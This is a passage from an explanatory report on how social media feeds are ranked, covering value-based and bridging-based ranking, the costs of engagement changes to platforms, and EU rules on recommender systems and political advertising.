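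Suppose a user sets caring to 1, tradition to 0.5, power to −1 and everything else to 0. A post about neighbours restoring a village chapel might score 5 for caring, 4 for tradition and 0 for power, for a total of 5 + 2 − 0 = 7. A commentator's boast that his party has crushed its rivals might score 0 for caring, 2 for tradition and 6 for power, for a total of 0 + 1 − 6 = −5. Neither total depends on how many people are likely to reply to the post.

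The method relies on the language model to score each post, so the researchers compared its scores with human ratings of 4,562 posts. The model's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points on a seven-level scale, while a single human rater differed from the average of the others by 1.07. The model therefore did about as well as a person, although an error of one point on that scale is not small.

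In the first experiment, 141 American users saw two unlabelled versions of their own feed side by side. One was in X's order, and the software had ranked the other by a single value that the user held strongly. Participants identified the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They always recognised feeds ranked by concern for nature but did no better than chance with "interpersonal conformity", the wish to avoid upsetting others.

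Another 250 people set the sliders themselves. According to the project's website, also titled *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, they chose correctly in 72.6% of cases when they had used one slider and 61.5% when they had used several. Evidently, people find it harder to tell whether a feed matches their settings when they have used several sliders.

The value-based order was almost unrelated to X's order. The researchers compared the two with Kendall's tau, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of posts in the same order. Identical rankings score 1, opposite rankings score −1, and unrelated ones score about 0. The average over 188 feeds was 0.06, so the two rankings agreed on about 53% of pairs.

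The website presents this as evidence that current algorithms "fundamentally do not reflect users' desired values", which goes further than the figure allows. A tau near zero means that X's order is unrelated to the values people chose, not opposed to them. The posts also all came from the For You feed, so X's software had already picked them from a much larger pool. If that selection had favoured a user's values, comparing the order of those posts would not reveal it.

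The experiments established that the sliders change feeds in ways users can see. They did not test whether people preferred the new feeds, kept using them or felt differently about politics. The earlier test by Milli and colleagues provides more useful evidence on what people want. It also exposed a drawback of ranking by stated preference, which removed political opponents' posts along with hostility.

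Ranking by values could have the same drawback. Someone who ranks tradition and public safety highest may get a conservative feed, and someone who chooses equality and nature may get a green one, even if neither mentioned politics. Epstein, who worked on both value studies, told 404 Media that feeds where everything matches a person's values would be "a very scary and dark reality". He guessed that many people value meeting different views and would say so if asked, but said he had no data on this. Stanford HAI reports that his team has released a browser extension that ranks feeds by stated values. The extension could eventually provide such data.

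### Ranking by approval across political divides

Researchers at Stanford suggest another answer to the echo-chamber problem, which is to promote posts that people on both sides approve of. This is usually called bridging-based ranking.

A hypothetical site has 700 left-wing users and 300 right-wing ones. A post mocking the right-wing candidate pleases 80% of the left and 10% of the right. A post explaining how to vote by mail pleases 55% of the left and 50% of the right.

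| | Mocking post | Voting guide |
|---|---|---|
| Users who approve | 590 | 535 |
| Approval averaged over the two sides | 45% | 52.5% |
| Gap between the sides | 70 points | 5 points |

A ranking by total approval puts the mocking post first, while a ranking that gives each side equal weight puts the guide first. The software can infer the sides from people's past ratings, without data on how anyone votes, because people who agree with each other tend to approve of the same things.

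X uses this method for Community Notes, the short corrections that volunteers attach to misleading posts. In simplified form, its model treats a volunteer's rating of a note as

rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The last term accounts for the approval that a note gets from people who share its outlook. The remaining approval measures the note's helpfulness, and X shows the note to everyone only if that value is high enough. A note that one side likes and the other dislikes scores poorly even if the first side is much larger.

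Field evidence for Community Notes is encouraging. Twitter's researchers reported in 2022 that people who saw notes chosen in this way were less likely to reshare the post. In 2025 Isaac Slaughter and colleagues estimated that reposts fell by almost half once a note appeared. The effect over a post's whole life was much smaller, because most of the spread happens before volunteers agree on a note.

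Bridging is harder to apply to a feed than to a set of factual corrections. Approval from both sides doesn't make a statement true, and a well-documented report that a governing party hid a deficit will probably annoy that party's supporters, so bridging would rank it below something blander. The result also depends on which divide the software finds. If it balances left against right, a complaint from a small linguistic minority may rank low because neither large camp cares about it. Politicians would adapt to this objective too, perhaps by writing more about potholes and less about taxes. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues on X, moving hostile posts down the feed made people warmer towards their opponents. That supports part of the idea, but the experiment did not test promoting posts that both sides like.

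### What a change costs the company

The best-known evidence of what engagement ranking is worth to a company comes from tests of chronological feeds. In the 2020 experiments with Meta, people switched to a chronological feed spent about 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. In a 2018 internal test at Facebook, which kept some of the usual ranking rules, time spent had fallen only 3% after ten days, but the drop was still growing, and comments and other "meaningful interactions" had fallen by about 20%. On X, Gauthier and colleagues found that switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased engagement.

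If advertising revenue fell in proportion to time spent, a 3% drop in time spent would have cost Meta about $1.65 billion in the first quarter of 2026, though the company might have recovered some of that by placing ads closer together. An experiment on a few users also misses part of the loss, because when some people stop commenting, everyone else has fewer comments to come back for.

Turning the ranking off reduces engagement the most, and narrower changes can reduce it much less. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite early research in which moving anti-democratic posts down the feed had no measurable effect on engagement. But in 2023, George Beknazar-Yuzbashev and co-authors used a browser tool to hide the most toxic 7% of what people saw on Facebook, and estimated that people then consumed 20% less content. If that is right, users skipped almost two ordinary posts for every toxic one hidden,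 which seems like a lot. Dropouts from the study may have distorted the estimate.

Companies most want people to keep coming back over the years. Clicks and replies matter mainly as a proxy for that, and sometimes they are a poor one. When YouTube switched its objective from clicks to viewing time in 2012, clicks fell at first, but more people stayed with the service in the long run. In most of Facebook's experiments, users were more likely to stay when the company demoted sensational headlines, copied posts and links to pages full of ads. These posts disappoint the people who click on them, so a company that wants to keep its users has its own reason to get rid of them.

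Unlike clickbait, abuse and fierce partisanship keep many users coming back, and platforms have often lost users when they reduced such content. Long-term thinking therefore removes much of the conflict over clickbait but less of it over political hostility. Surveys don't fully resolve the conflict either, because people often describe false stories as informative or worth their time.

A company that makes its feed calmer loses more revenue if its competitors don't do the same. Suppose two networks each have 100 million users and earn $10 a year from each user. If one makes its feed calmer and 4 million users move to its livelier rival, it loses $40 million a year. If both make their feeds calmer, users have no reason to switch, and each network loses only the 1 million users who find another pastime, or $10 million a year. In this example, a rule that binds both networks would cut the loss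 by three-quarters. The loss would disappear only if the calmer feeds also brought back enough people who had left because of the arguments.

### What EU law requires of large platforms

The European Union has such a rule, but the strictest parts of its Digital Services Act (DSA) apply only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A smaller rival could still attract users who miss the arguments.

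Article 34 requires these companies to assess, at least once a year, the risks arising from the design, operation and use of their services. One category of risk is "actual or foreseeable negative effects on civic discourse and electoral processes" (Sekwenz and Gsenger, 2025, *Mapping Compliance*). The companies must examine their recommender systems, their content moderation, their terms and conditions, their use of data, and how they select and deliver ads. Independent auditors then check the work.

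The wording covers effects that nobody intended. If a platform learns that its ranking rewards parties for attacking each other, it has to treat this as a possible risk, even if it only wanted more comments. The assessment must also consider deliberate manipulation, such as a network of fake accounts.

Article 35 requires companies to respond with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures. Its examples include testing and adapting recommender systems and changing how ads work, but it prescribes no particular weight or objective. A separate article requires platforms to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. The European Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

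The Commission has taken these steps against social networks on matters connected with elections or ranking:

| Date | Company | Step |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | X | Opened an investigation that includes risks to civic discourse and elections |
| April 2024 | Meta | Opened an investigation into deceptive ads and the demotion of political posts |
| December 2024 | TikTok | Opened an investigation into election risks after Romania's annulled vote |
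| December 2025 | X | Imposed a fine of €120 million |
| January 2026 | X | Extended its investigation to recommender systems, including the switch to a Grok-based one |
| February 2026 | TikTok | Issued a preliminary finding that features such as endless scrolling and autoplay broke the law |

The Commission fined X over its paid blue tick, which could mislead users about who had been verified, gaps in its ad library, and obstacles for researchers who wanted data. The fine did not concern X's ranking. An official can show that an ad library lacks a required entry by looking at it, but showing that a ranking formula has harmed civic discourse requires the kind of evidence that researchers have spent a decade trying to collect.

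The preliminary finding against TikTok deals directly with features that increase viewing time, but it is based on users' well-being, not politics. TikTok had a chance to reply before any final decision.

### The end of political ads on Google and Meta in the EU

A more specific EU law, the Regulation on the Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising, has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Every political ad must carry a label that identifies who paid for it and which vote or law it concerns. A notice gives further details, including the cost and any targeting. In the three months before an election, sponsors from outside the EU may not buy ads about it.

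The regulation covers ad delivery as well as targeting. Ali and colleagues found that, during delivery, Facebook steered each candidate's ads towards that candidate's supporters. A platform may use someone's personal data to decide whether to show them a political ad only if it collected the data from that person and they explicitly agreed to this use. It may not build profiles from sensitive data, such as political opinions or religion, even with consent. Under these rules, a platform could not have predicted Maria's and Tom's clicks from what it had inferred about their politics.

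Nobody has seen how Meta's or Google's auctions would work under these rules, because both companies left the market. Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop selling political ads in the EU, and Meta made the same announcement in July 2025. Google objected that the rules defined political ads too broadly for it to identify them all reliably, and that it lacked dependable data on local elections in 27 countries. Meta called the requirements unworkable. Politicians can still post on both companies' services for free, but they can't pay to promote those posts.

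A platform that bans political ads must still decide which ads are political. Sekwenz and Gsenger describe how it can err in both directions, such as by flagging a building company's ad or missing a party's invitation to an event. They also point out that TikTok, which already banned political ads, had failed a test of its ban. Political ads that the platform misses are harder for researchers to find because they aren't labelled as political, and the ad-library studies described earlier relied on those labels.

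The experiment in which Meta removed political ads from American users' feeds suggests that the average voter will notice little difference. But losing ads may affect some parties more than others. Suppose a governing party has 200,000 followers, a new local party has 5,000, and each post reaches a tenth of them. The governing party gets 20,000 views per post and the new party gets 500. At €5 per thousand views, the new party could once have bought the other 19,500 for less than €100. Without ads, it has to get them through the platform's ranking, which tends to place posts that start arguments higher.

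American data give this worry some support. Erika Franklin Fowler and colleagues compared candidates' advertising on Facebook and television in 2018 and found that a much wider range of candidates advertised on Facebook, especially in races for lower offices. Candidates who used both were also less negative on Facebook than on television, so the posts that replace Facebook ads may well be harsher.

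The change could help or hurt populists. In Germany, their ads had earned more impressions per euro than other parties' ads, so they have lost a cheap source of views. But accounts linked to the AfD also did well in X's ranked feed without paying. To measure the effect, researchers could compare how views were divided between large and small parties in EU countries before and after October 2025, with Britain as a control because parties there can still buy ads on Facebook.

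### Objections to regulating the ranking

Critics of the DSA say that "negative effects on civic discourse" could mean almost anything, and that companies will hide lawful political speech to avoid a large fine. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee called the law a foreign censorship threat in a July 2025 report. Sekwenz and Gsenger, who support the law's aims, acknowledge that harmful speech is hard to distinguish from illegal speech, and that disinformation is hard for software to detect when people can't agree on a definition.

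Defenders reply that the law regulates systems, not individual posts. They argue that giving replies less weight doesn't hide any particular person's opinion, and that the platform was already choosing which posts to show. The law also requires companies to assess the risk of harm to freedom of expression. This requirement can protect political speech, as in the Commission's investigation of Meta, which is partly about whether Meta wrongly pushed political posts down the feed.

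This answer is more convincing for weights than for values. A rule about replies applies to every party, although those that rely on arguments will lose more reach. A rule that promotes "tolerance" or demotes "power" requires someone to decide which values to promote or demote. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recognise that a platform or government could use their method to force values on a population, which is one reason to let users control the sliders.

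But companies that run recommenders reported that only 1–2% of their users adjusted any control, according to *Beyond Engagement*, Partnership on AI's summary of a 2020 workshop. Even if better controls raised that share tenfold, at least 80% of users would still have the default settings. The summary also suggests paying a panel of users to answer frequent questions about their feeds, because unpaid surveys tire people out and attract an unrepresentative group. The panel's answers could then help set the default for everyone else.

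Measurement is the other difficulty. Outside auditors have only "black-box access" to personalisation algorithms, according to Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. Auditors can see a system's outputs but not how it works, so the paper proposes using AI agents to audit on a much larger scale. Published code has been of limited help. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), researchers objected that X's January release did not offer the kind of transparency that would help anyone understand the site. X has since published its weights, but outsiders still can't confirm that the live site uses them.

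The DSA gives regulators a way round this. They can require a platform to explain how it designed and tested its algorithms, and approved researchers can apply for internal data on risks, such as risks to elections. A platform can also produce good evidence with little effort by leaving a random group of users on the old setting whenever it changes a weight. X could have tested Bier's 90% figure by keeping the reply bonus at 5 for 1% of its users for three months and publishing the share of hostile posts in both groups' feeds.
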